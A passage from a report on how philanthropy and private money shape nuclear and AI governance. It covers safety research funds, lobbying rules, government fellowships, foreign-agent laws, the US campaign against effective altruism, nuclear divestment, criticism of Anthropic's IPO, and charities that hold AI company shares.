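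The AI Safety Fund is closer to security work and much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It had just over $10 million for outside research on the risks of frontier models and ways to test them. By December 2025 it had announced two rounds of grants and still had some money left, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

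Government institutes now do similar research, but the fund's founders make the products under study. At first, a nonprofit called the Meridian Institute ran the fund independently of the companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund's management. The fund's rules had also limited the first grants to research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That excluded unreleased models, to which outsiders have the least access.

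Britain's AI Security Institute has gone furthest in mixing public and private money. Its alignment research programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, of which £5.6 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI, according to a government announcement republished by Granted AI. Microsoft and others also contributed.

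The institute chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, says that these grants used the whole £27 million. The government said only that the fund would make £27 million available and that the 60 grants were the first awards. The institute planned a second round for the summer, so either it had not yet committed all the money or it expected more.

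Having a public body choose the projects gives some protection against donors who want flattering results. But OpenAI's contribution is company money, and the institute also tests OpenAI's models. A foundation with no stake in the company could give the same £5.6 million without creating this conflict of interest.

### Whether gifts let governments off

If donors pay whenever a government fails to, officials may learn to wait for the donors. NTI worried about this from the start. When it announced the Vinca gift, NTI (2002) said that it generally did not take on work that was inherently the government's. Nunn called on Congress to give officials more flexible funds so that they would not need private help again.

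Later events partly confirmed the worry. At a meeting with congressional staff that autumn, Holgate heard senior officials from the State and Energy departments say they already had all the authority and money they needed. She was "absolutely flabbergasted", because the State Department had told NTI the opposite a year earlier. Bleek found that such statements made it harder to persuade Congress to change the law. The gift had solved the officials' immediate problem, and they no longer had an embarrassing failure to explain.

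The government nevertheless kept paying for removals. In September 2003 it funded the removal of 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Romania, and in 2004 the Energy Department created a permanent programme for such operations. Romania may have asked for less than Yugoslavia did, so its case does not prove that Washington had become more flexible. But NTI's $5 million does not appear to have made the United States less willing to spend its own money on the problem. The Vinca operation may even have helped by showing what a removal involved.

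Supporters of conditional gifts have a stronger reply, because Buffett's offer gave governments nothing unless they paid twice as much. They did pay, though some might have done so anyway. The United States had announced a fuel reserve in 2005, a year before Buffett's offer, and Russia set up another at Angarsk in Siberia. Both governments were evidently willing to finance reserves they controlled. But neither had financed one that belonged to the IAEA, and that is probably where the offer made a difference.

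A matching condition would have been a poor choice for Vinca. If NTI had refused to pay until the State Department contributed twice as much toward handling the spent fuel, and the department had declined, the uranium would have stayed in Belgrade. A donor can credibly threaten to withhold money only if delay is tolerable. Delay was tolerable for the fuel bank because no reactor was about to run out of fuel.

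Britain's Alignment Project has grown along with its private contributions, but growth alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's money added to public spending or replaced money the Treasury would otherwise have provided. The government could make this easier to judge by publishing its own contribution to each round separately. If that contribution fell whenever a company gave more, the gifts would be replacing public money.

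Current AI, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project all combine money from several sources, but none is known to have a donor like Buffett, who would pay only if states contributed a fixed multiple of his gift. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted philanthropies to help fund regional pools of AI chips. An offer like Buffett's would suit these pools because chips, like reactor fuel, have a price that donors can split. States would still have to agree on who owned the chips and who could use them, and for the fuel bank those questions took far longer to settle than the funding.

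## Relations with governments

The Nuclear Threat Initiative made itself useful to governments by contributing $50 million to the fuel bank, but its officials were still not in the room when the IAEA's board voted.

A nonprofit can advise government officials, supply them with staff, take public money, or oppose what the government does.

| Relation | What the nonprofit gains | What it may cost in independence | Example |
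|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A hearing before officials decide | Pressure to suggest only what officials might accept | The Harvard team that briefed senators in 1991 |
| Supplier of staff | People in office who understand its subject | Reluctance to criticise possible employers | Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington |
| Recipient of public money | Income and official recognition | Exposure to budget cuts and to the government's choice of questions | ICAN, which took money from Norway and Switzerland |
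| Opponent | Freedom to criticise, and public attention | Little at first, but it may lose meetings and attract investigations | Public Citizen, which takes no government money |

Advisers' influence depends on who is in power. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of MacArthur's nuclear programme, found that grantees' proposals had reached senior congressional staff and a range of government departments. The grantees had trouble influencing top officials in President Trump's first administration, mainly because the administration doubted the value of multilateral agreements.

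Persbo and Seyle call public money a logical source of funding for nuclear groups, since managing nuclear risk serves the public. Groups that accept government money do not always follow the government's position. ICAN kept campaigning for the nuclear ban treaty even when Norway, one of its funders, stayed away from the negotiations. Having other donors made it easier for ICAN to depart from Norway's position.

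A group can also oppose one part of a government while advising another. In February 2026 Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, testified to a House committee on foreign influence that the Trump administration was "systematically dismantling" the bodies meant to detect such influence (Weissman, 2026).

### Where advice ends and lobbying begins

American tax law lets charities do a limited amount of lobbying, but private foundations owe a 20 per cent tax on any money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. The law defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence particular legislation, so much of what most people would call lobbying does not count.

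| What a researcher does | Does it count as lobbying under the tax rules? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a study with enough facts for readers to judge a bill for themselves | No, even if the study reaches a conclusion |
| Advises a congressional committee that has asked for help in writing | No |
| Urges an agency to change a regulation | No |
| Urges a senator's aide to support a particular bill | Yes |
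| Asks the public to write to senators about a particular bill | Yes |
| Urges senators to support a treaty that American diplomats are negotiating | Yes |

Under US tax rules on lobbying, a proposed treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative starts negotiating it. Foundations can therefore fund work arguing that the world needs an AI treaty, but they would have to be more careful if the United States began to negotiate one.

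Foundations may still support groups that lobby. Gienapp and colleagues explain that MacArthur could fund a project that included lobbying if the budget listed the lobbying separately, the grant was smaller than the project's non-lobbying costs, and none of the grant was earmarked for lobbying. Alternatively, MacArthur could bar a grantee from lobbying with the grant but let it lobby with other funds within the legal limits.

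Suppose a nonprofit's project costs $1 million, including $100,000 for lobbying. A foundation could give $800,000, and the nonprofit could raise the other $200,000 from individuals and pay for the lobbying out of that. The foundation would have obeyed the law, although the project might not exist without its grant. The law restricts a group more if all its income comes from foundations that forbid lobbying, because it has no other money to lobby with.

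Donors can avoid these limits by giving through a company instead of a foundation. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund set up as a limited liability company. Anthropic has voluntarily promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which is roughly what the law would require of a foundation.

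The Nunn-Lugar case was close to the legal boundary between analysis and lobbying. Ashton Carter's Carnegie-funded study of Soviet weapons was analysis, which a foundation may support. But Carter also stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill, which looks more like lobbying, since the exception for technical advice requires a written request from a committee or similar body. Whether the drafting counted as lobbying would depend on what the senators had asked for and who was paying for Carter's time.

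A better test than the legal one would be whether the expert would have reported an unwelcome answer. An adviser might have told Nunn that Soviet weapons were safe if the evidence had pointed that way, whereas a lobbyist settles on the answer before starting. Tax inspectors cannot apply this test because they cannot check what someone would have said if the evidence had been different.

### Fellows in government offices

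Outside organizations have paid for fellows to work in the U.S. Congress since 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed its first scientists there. A fellow who drafts a bill in a senator's office is doing the senator's work, so the limits on lobbying do not apply. Congress has needed technical help even more since 1995, when it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment.

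The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains fellows in AI and biotechnology and helps them find posts in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which had also been an early backer of OpenAI, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI was reportedly $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

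In October 2023 Politico published a critical investigation by Bordelon of the Horizon AI fellowship programme. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows. According to a summary in *Billionaire-backed Horizon AI fellowship network embeds advisers across US government*, the fellows were pressing policymakers to put the risk of human extinction at the top of the agenda. This focus could draw attention away from bias, privacy and lost jobs, and help the large AI companies with ties to the network.

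In its defence, Horizon says that it is nonpartisan and takes no position on legislation, and that host offices decide whom to accept and what the fellows do. This is a good answer to the charge that a donor controls the fellows. It is less convincing on the choice of experts, because Horizon selects the people whom the offices consider, and a small office will find it hard to refuse a free expert.

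House ethics guidance allows an outside body to pay a fellow if the programme is mainly educational and the fellow's duties do not benefit the sponsor. The second condition is easy to apply to a sponsor that sells something. It is harder to apply to Horizon, because its funder wanted better AI policy and almost any competent work on AI could serve that goal.

A list of placements shows access but not influence. To show influence, critics would need to compare bills from offices with fellows to bills from similar offices without them, and check whether the offices with fellows paid less attention to privacy or jobs. The comparison would be imperfect, because offices already worried about extinction may be more likely to ask for a fellow.

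Later criticism came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* said fellows had sometimes worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals. It noted that many in the movement support limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy many Republicans also favour.

The programme has continued despite both attacks. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offered placements of up to two years and a network of more than 85 fellows and alumni. In August 2026 Horizon ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard career services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). This partnership makes it harder to describe Horizon as a project of the left.

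Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That figure will please donors who want to build a field, but critics can also cite it, because it means the fellows' influence outlasts their fellowships. The nuclear precedent is Carter and Perry, who had foundation support before they ran the Pentagon.

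### Getting into the room at the UN

Nonprofits usually enter UN meetings through the Economic and Social Council, which has given more than 6,000 of them "consultative status". This status lets them attend many meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak, but not vote. A committee of 19 governments examines the applications, and any member can delay one by asking more questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years, largely because of questions from India, before the council granted it the status in 2022.

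At NPT review conferences, nonprofits can watch the open sessions and address delegates at a set time, but governments negotiate the difficult passages in private. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is more open to nonprofits, requiring members to invite relevant ones to their meetings as observers. This reflects how much ICAN and its partners did to bring the treaty about.

In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for the UN's two AI bodies, which are open in different ways. The scientific panel's 40 members serve as individuals, so a researcher from a nonprofit can hold a seat but the nonprofit itself cannot. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

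The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments in which companies, academics and nonprofits can also take part. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Taking part is easier than joining the panel but probably matters less, because the dialogue does not negotiate binding rules. If governments begin to write the framework that Guterres wants, nonprofits will also need access to those negotiations. Governments have not yet decided who may attend them.

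### Ten million dollars for middle powers

Many donors no longer wait for governments to meet before acting. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic, opened a call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The call offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, and the foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks.

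The call concerns powers such as Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. It assumes that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and that the United States or China will build it first. The other powers still have something to bargain with, including parts of the chip supply chain, large markets, skilled officials and diplomatic contacts. They could also test models independently or act as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the United States and China.

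Astralis Foundation wants projects that help these governments recognise what is at stake, build leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the great powers coordinate. It also wants to train more people to work on these questions. Its six advisers include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The call therefore combines field-building with an attempt to change several governments' positions at once. It has some precedents, such as the EU's AI Act and Britain's AI institute, which other countries copied. Its weakest assumption is that middle powers will be willing to use their leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it has restricted sales to China partly because Washington asked it to. Using the same leverage on American companies would be much harder for a country that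 relies on American protection.

Disclosure rules for this work also vary by government. A think tank that meets EU officials to influence policy would normally join the EU's transparency register. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a think tank could make the same case to a British minister without appearing on it.

### Foreign money and foreign agents

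A donor who tries to influence several governments is foreign to most of them. In 2012 Russia began requiring nonprofits that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that in Russian suggests spying. A 2015 law let prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" and punish Russians who took part in its work.

That July, the upper house of Russia's parliament put MacArthur on a list of groups it wanted prosecutors to investigate under the new law. The foundation announced that it would close its Moscow office, after more than twenty years and $173 million in grants in Russia. Prosecutors banned the Open Society Foundations in November. In April 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia also closed the Moscow centre of the Carnegie Endowment, which had employed some of the country's best-known independent experts on arms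 control.

These laws hurt Russian researchers more than the foundations, which could spend their money elsewhere. MacArthur kept funding talks between Americans and Russians, and Gienapp and colleagues credit its grantees with helping keep such channels open. But Russians who work with a banned organisation risk prosecution, so the independent experts foundations most wanted to hear from had the strongest reason not to take part.

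Russian officials compared their law to America's Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The American law applies only to people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, organisation or person, so receiving foreign money is not enough. It exempts academic and scientific work unless the work becomes political. This exemption may or may not cover a foreign think tank that sends staff to Washington to recommend a policy.

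In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about GovAI, a British nonprofit that had not registered as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he objected that GovAI had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied lawmakers and officials, sent comments to federal agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI. Agencies had invited the comments, and the Senate had organized the forum. Some of the activities Cruz treated as foreign lobbying would therefore probably count as advice under the tax rules. The Justice Department has not publicly brought a case against GovAI.

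*FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a list kept by the legal nonprofit ICNL, shows dozens of such requests since 2018. One concerned the International Crisis Group's alleged links with Iran. In 2018 a House committee investigated whether the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, should register as a foreign agent. The inquiry ended when Democrats took over the committee.

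In July 2026 six House members asked for an investigation of groups that oppose new AI infrastructure. Their letter, from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), mainly concerns a network that they connect to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and it does not mention effective altruism. But they also ask whether "any organizations" that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. The letter relies on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which also blames "foreign-billionaire dark money", a phrase that could include foreign donors to AI safety.

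### The American campaign against effective altruism

The second Trump administration distrusted AI safety groups from the start. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". His view was common among Trump officials at the time, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence (Fortune, 2025).

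David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), he was alleging a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires. The claim is partly true. A few donors linked to effective altruism supply most of the money for AI safety, several of their grantees want tougher rules, and $1 billion is a plausible total for two years of grants at the 2025 rate. But most of these grants are publicly disclosed, and many pay for technical research that AI companies also use.

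The attacks intensified greatly in September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development. Trump described fears about AI as a hoax. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The posts were part of a wider pro-AI meme campaign, which Gold (2026) covered that week in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Trump's allies then began attacking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* reported (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

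The administration's main argument is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to rules that bind only American companies, but it has less force against an agreement that binds both countries, which the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have asked for. Trump agreed to "minimum guardrails" with Xi two months after the campaign began, so officials can attack the movement and still accept part of what its members want.

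The campaign has not obviously changed public opinion. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the attacks. News about AI itself could explain any such growth.

Effective altruists have mostly responded to criticism by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the attention is a chance to explain them better. He also said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The gap is narrowing at Coefficient, the movement's largest funder, where about half of the money it expects to give in 2026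 is for catastrophic risks, mostly from AI.

A White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for animals. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and he contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. His reply is a strong defence of the movement's charity, but it does not answer the complaint about AI rules.

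Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that many members of the effective altruism movement, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, but that much of the movement has stayed silent. eNCA reports that the movement has no leader to speak for it, which Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can considers a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

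In September 2026 a group of senators wrote to the Treasury about press reports that officials planned to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations, which fund AI work among other causes. The senators noted that federal law forbids senior officials from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, an offense punishable by up to five years in prison (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The reported targets did not include the main AI safety funders.

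A nonprofit that loses its tax exemption can still publish and campaign, but its donors can no longer deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Private foundations must also supervise their grants to it much more closely, which would discourage many of them from giving. Public Citizen refuses government money, which protects it from budget cuts but not from losing its exemption.

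## Relations with investors and companies

Public Citizen keeps more distance from business than most nonprofits that work on nuclear or AI policy. Some nonprofits press investors to stop financing a company, while others take grants from the industry they study. A few own part of that industry, and one of these, the OpenAI Foundation, also controls an AI company. An outside critic may have no effect, a grantee may soften its findings, and an owner stands to lose money if governments adopt strict rules.

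### Banks that finance nuclear weapons

Divestment means selling, or refusing to hold, investments in a company because of what it does. The best-known nuclear divestment campaign is *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports that began in 2012 and that ICAN has published with PAX, a Dutch peace organisation.

The researchers use contracts and company records to identify businesses that make or maintain nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. They then search financial databases for banks, insurers and pension funds that have lent to these businesses, helped them issue shares or bonds, or hold a substantial amount of either. The February 2025 edition named 260 such institutions, down from 287 the year before. Their shares and bonds in 24 companies were worth about $514 billion, more than the 287 had held. Rising share prices can increase the total even while investors are leaving.

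These sums overstate how much financing goes to the weapons. A general loan to Boeing counts in full, although Boeing earns most of its money from other products.

Some institutions have changed their policies. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The announcement came six months after 122 states voted for the ban treaty, so it is reasonable evidence that the campaign and the treaty influenced the fund. Norway's government pension fund also excludes nuclear weapons producers, but it is a weaker example because it adopted its ethical rules in 2004, before ICAN or the reports existed.

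There is much less evidence that divestment affected the producers. When a pension fund sells a share, another investor buys it, and the company loses no money. Divestment hurts the company only if so many investors refuse its shares that it has to offer better terms to raise new money. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that ethical investors are too few to have much effect on those terms. Refusing to lend is more direct, but the main customers for nuclear weapons are governments, which can pay a contractor more if its borrowing becomes expensive.

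No major producer is known to have stopped making nuclear weapons because of divestment. The American company Textron did stop making cluster bombs in 2016, after years on a similar PAX list, but it cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. The lost orders seem to have mattered more than divestment, and governments are still buying nuclear weapons.

### The statement against Anthropic

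On 18 November 2026, Anthropic set the price for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The same day, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Pressure on investors could have had more effect at that moment because buyers in an initial public offering pay the company itself.

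According to Constantin (2026), the Center made three main charges against Anthropic in *‘Not a safe AI company’*: that it warns about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, but presents it to investors as an advantage; that it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally; and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

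The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already noted Anthropic's weaker pause commitments, but they found a similar retreat at three other companies and gave Anthropic the best overall grade. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but objects that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and political support while racing.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company can succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called this "a race to the top". Four companies have retreated from their pause commitments, and competition seems to have weakened those promises, which is evidence against the theory. The theory could still be right about other practices, such as testing models before release.

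The statement did not visibly deter investors. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. The company sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so buyers who worried about such risks had already read about them. The statement also contained no request to refuse the shares.

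It may have had a better chance of influencing Anthropic's staff. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day trading began. Experienced researchers are harder to replace than shareholders. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so a few resignations would not slow it much.

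### Experts with industry funding

Many think tanks that study nuclear weapons take money from nuclear-armed governments and the companies that build the weapons. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, then both at Sciences Po in Paris, studied this funding in *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022). They collected what leading foreign-policy think tanks disclosed about their donors and interviewed people who had worked at think tanks or managed grants.

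They found that most of the think tanks took money from bodies with a stake in nuclear weapons. Their interviewees described some direct censorship, as well as analysts who avoided conclusions that might upset a donor and a selection process that favoured people whose views donors could accept.

Self-censorship rarely leaves a written record, so interviews are probably the best way to discover it. But interviews cannot show how common it is, or whether a think tank would have published different advice without the money, since donors may choose analysts who already agree with them. Researchers could test whether funding changes advice by comparing what think tanks recommended about Sentinel, America's new land-based nuclear missile, before and after they first took money from Northrop Grumman, which is building it.

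Pentagon contractors give think tanks large sums by the standards of nuclear philanthropy. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, calculated in January 2025 that the top 50 American think tanks had received about $35 million from these contractors since 2019. More than a third of the 50 disclosed nothing about their donors, so the true figure is probably higher. The Atlantic Council received the most, about $10 million. A year later it won the largest grant in the nuclear consortium's first round.

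Think tanks usually reply that donors have no say over their conclusions. That answers the charge of censorship, but analysts may still anticipate what donors want. A better reply is that think tanks have few other sources of money. Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from both the weapons industry and anti-nuclear activists, and relies on academic grants that few think tanks could win. Now that MacArthur has left the field, a think tank that turned down governments and contractors would have to compete for money from the few remaining foundations, which have goals of their own.

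Advocacy for nuclear power raises the same problem. *Glowing Reviews* (Williams and Dodd 2026) traces the current American campaign for it to a 2014 meeting in Silicon Valley of investors, policy experts and advocates. Williams and Dodd wrote the report for the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a longstanding opponent of nuclear power, although the report states that it takes no position on nuclear energy itself. The campaign matters to arms control because more reactors in more countries would give the IAEA more material to inspect.

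Williams and Dodd studied the tax filings of nine advocacy groups, whose combined revenue from 2014 to 2024 exceeded half a billion dollars. They also counted at least $54 million that nonprofits had spent solely on promoting nuclear power, or about $5 million a year. This figure includes advocacy spending regardless of who paid for it, so it cannot show how much influence the industry bought. In their summary, they say only that nuclear companies and investors gave millions of dollars.

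Williams and Dodd's more damaging finding is that the industry itself created some supposedly grassroots groups, and that some advocates made misleading or false claims of independence. A reader can take this seriously without sharing the Committee's view of reactors. Someone who believes in nuclear power can also invest in it, and Williams and Dodd accept that many advocates are sincere. But if an advocate hides an investment, the audience can't take it into account.

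AI companies also pay for advocacy. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has promised not to use its charitable fund's shares for lobbying, but that promise does not cover gifts from its other money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed Leading the Future, a political fund that favours lighter regulation. Because the stricter rules Public First Action wants would also affect Anthropic's competitors, the group cannot expect people to ignore where its money comes from.

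### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. It suspected them of working with a rival. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI sent the subpoenas during that lawsuit. The recipients included the AI policy group Encode, a small watchdog called The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

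Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

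But OpenAI asked for much more than financial records. It wanted Encode's communications about a California AI safety bill and The Midas Project's contacts with journalists and politicians about the restructuring. A list of donors would have answered the question about Musk's money. The wider demands could have revealed the critics' sources and plans, and gave the critics a reason to be more careful about whom they talked to.

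Courts can narrow an excessive subpoena, but the recipient has to pay a lawyer to request it. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group after the subpoenas. An OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Johnston still signed the statement against Anthropic a year later, but nobody knows how many smaller groups decided to avoid the subject.

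Critics with no connection to any AI company are also becoming harder to find. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a fund for local charities at the San Francisco Foundation, according to Canelakes. There is no sign that the gift was related to OpenAI, but if the foundation criticises OpenAI again, OpenAI can point out that the foundation manages a competitor's money.

### Foundations and donors that own AI companies

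The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board, according to Olson. At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares about $26.8 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). This made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

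The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. It has since approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes America's largest charity by assets").

The foundation's shares are probably worth more now. OpenAI's latest target valuation for a private share sale is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If the foundation still owned 26 per cent, its stake would be worth about $325 billion at that valuation. But OpenAI may not sell shares at that valuation, and issuing new shares could reduce the foundation's percentage.

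Anthropic has set up a charitable fund with 846.8 million of its shares, 5 per cent of the company. The shares traded at $119.68 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which made the fund's holding worth about $101 billion. Anthropic owns the fund outright. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund does not control the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. Anthropic has not promised any of the money to AI governance.

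Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their own shares to charity. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so the pledges were worth about $162 billion at the same price. The founders can withdraw the pledges, which the prospectus calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees have also made pledges, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give.

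Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who were already funding AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Tallinn has defended such investments as a way to displace money from people who care less about safety, but has also worried that they encourage more companies to build dangerous systems. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Coefficient Giving distributes most of the couple's donations. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

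Some evidence suggests that donors' shares do not stop grantees from criticising a company. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Berkeley centre that Coefficient helped to found, signed the statement against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, has also received grants from Coefficient. None of the signers shown on the statement's website is from METR or Redwood Research, but both may need Anthropic's cooperation to test its models, so their donors' shares are not the only possible explanation.

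Far more of this money may be coming. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the $37 billion would be twenty times what Manifund expects all funders to give to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI has not yet listed, but Anthropic alone accounted for almost $360 billion at its share price on 3 December, counting the fund, the founders' pledges, and the employees' pledges with the company's contributions.

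Most of this wealth exists only on paper. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait until November. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the Nunn-Lugar Act, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### What a strict rule would cost them

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Suppose governments agreed that no developer could train a larger model without an inspector's approval, and investors responded by valuing AI companies 20 per cent lower. The table compares the resulting loss on each stake with the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

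| Stake | Value | Loss | Loss in years of AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares, at the end of 2025 | $140 billion | $28 billion | 15 |
| The same stake, if it were 26 per cent of $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $65 billion | 35 |
| Anthropic's charitable fund, at $119.68 a share | $101 billion | $20 billion | 11 |
| Anthropic founders' pledged shares, at $119.68 | $162 billion | $32 billion | 17 |

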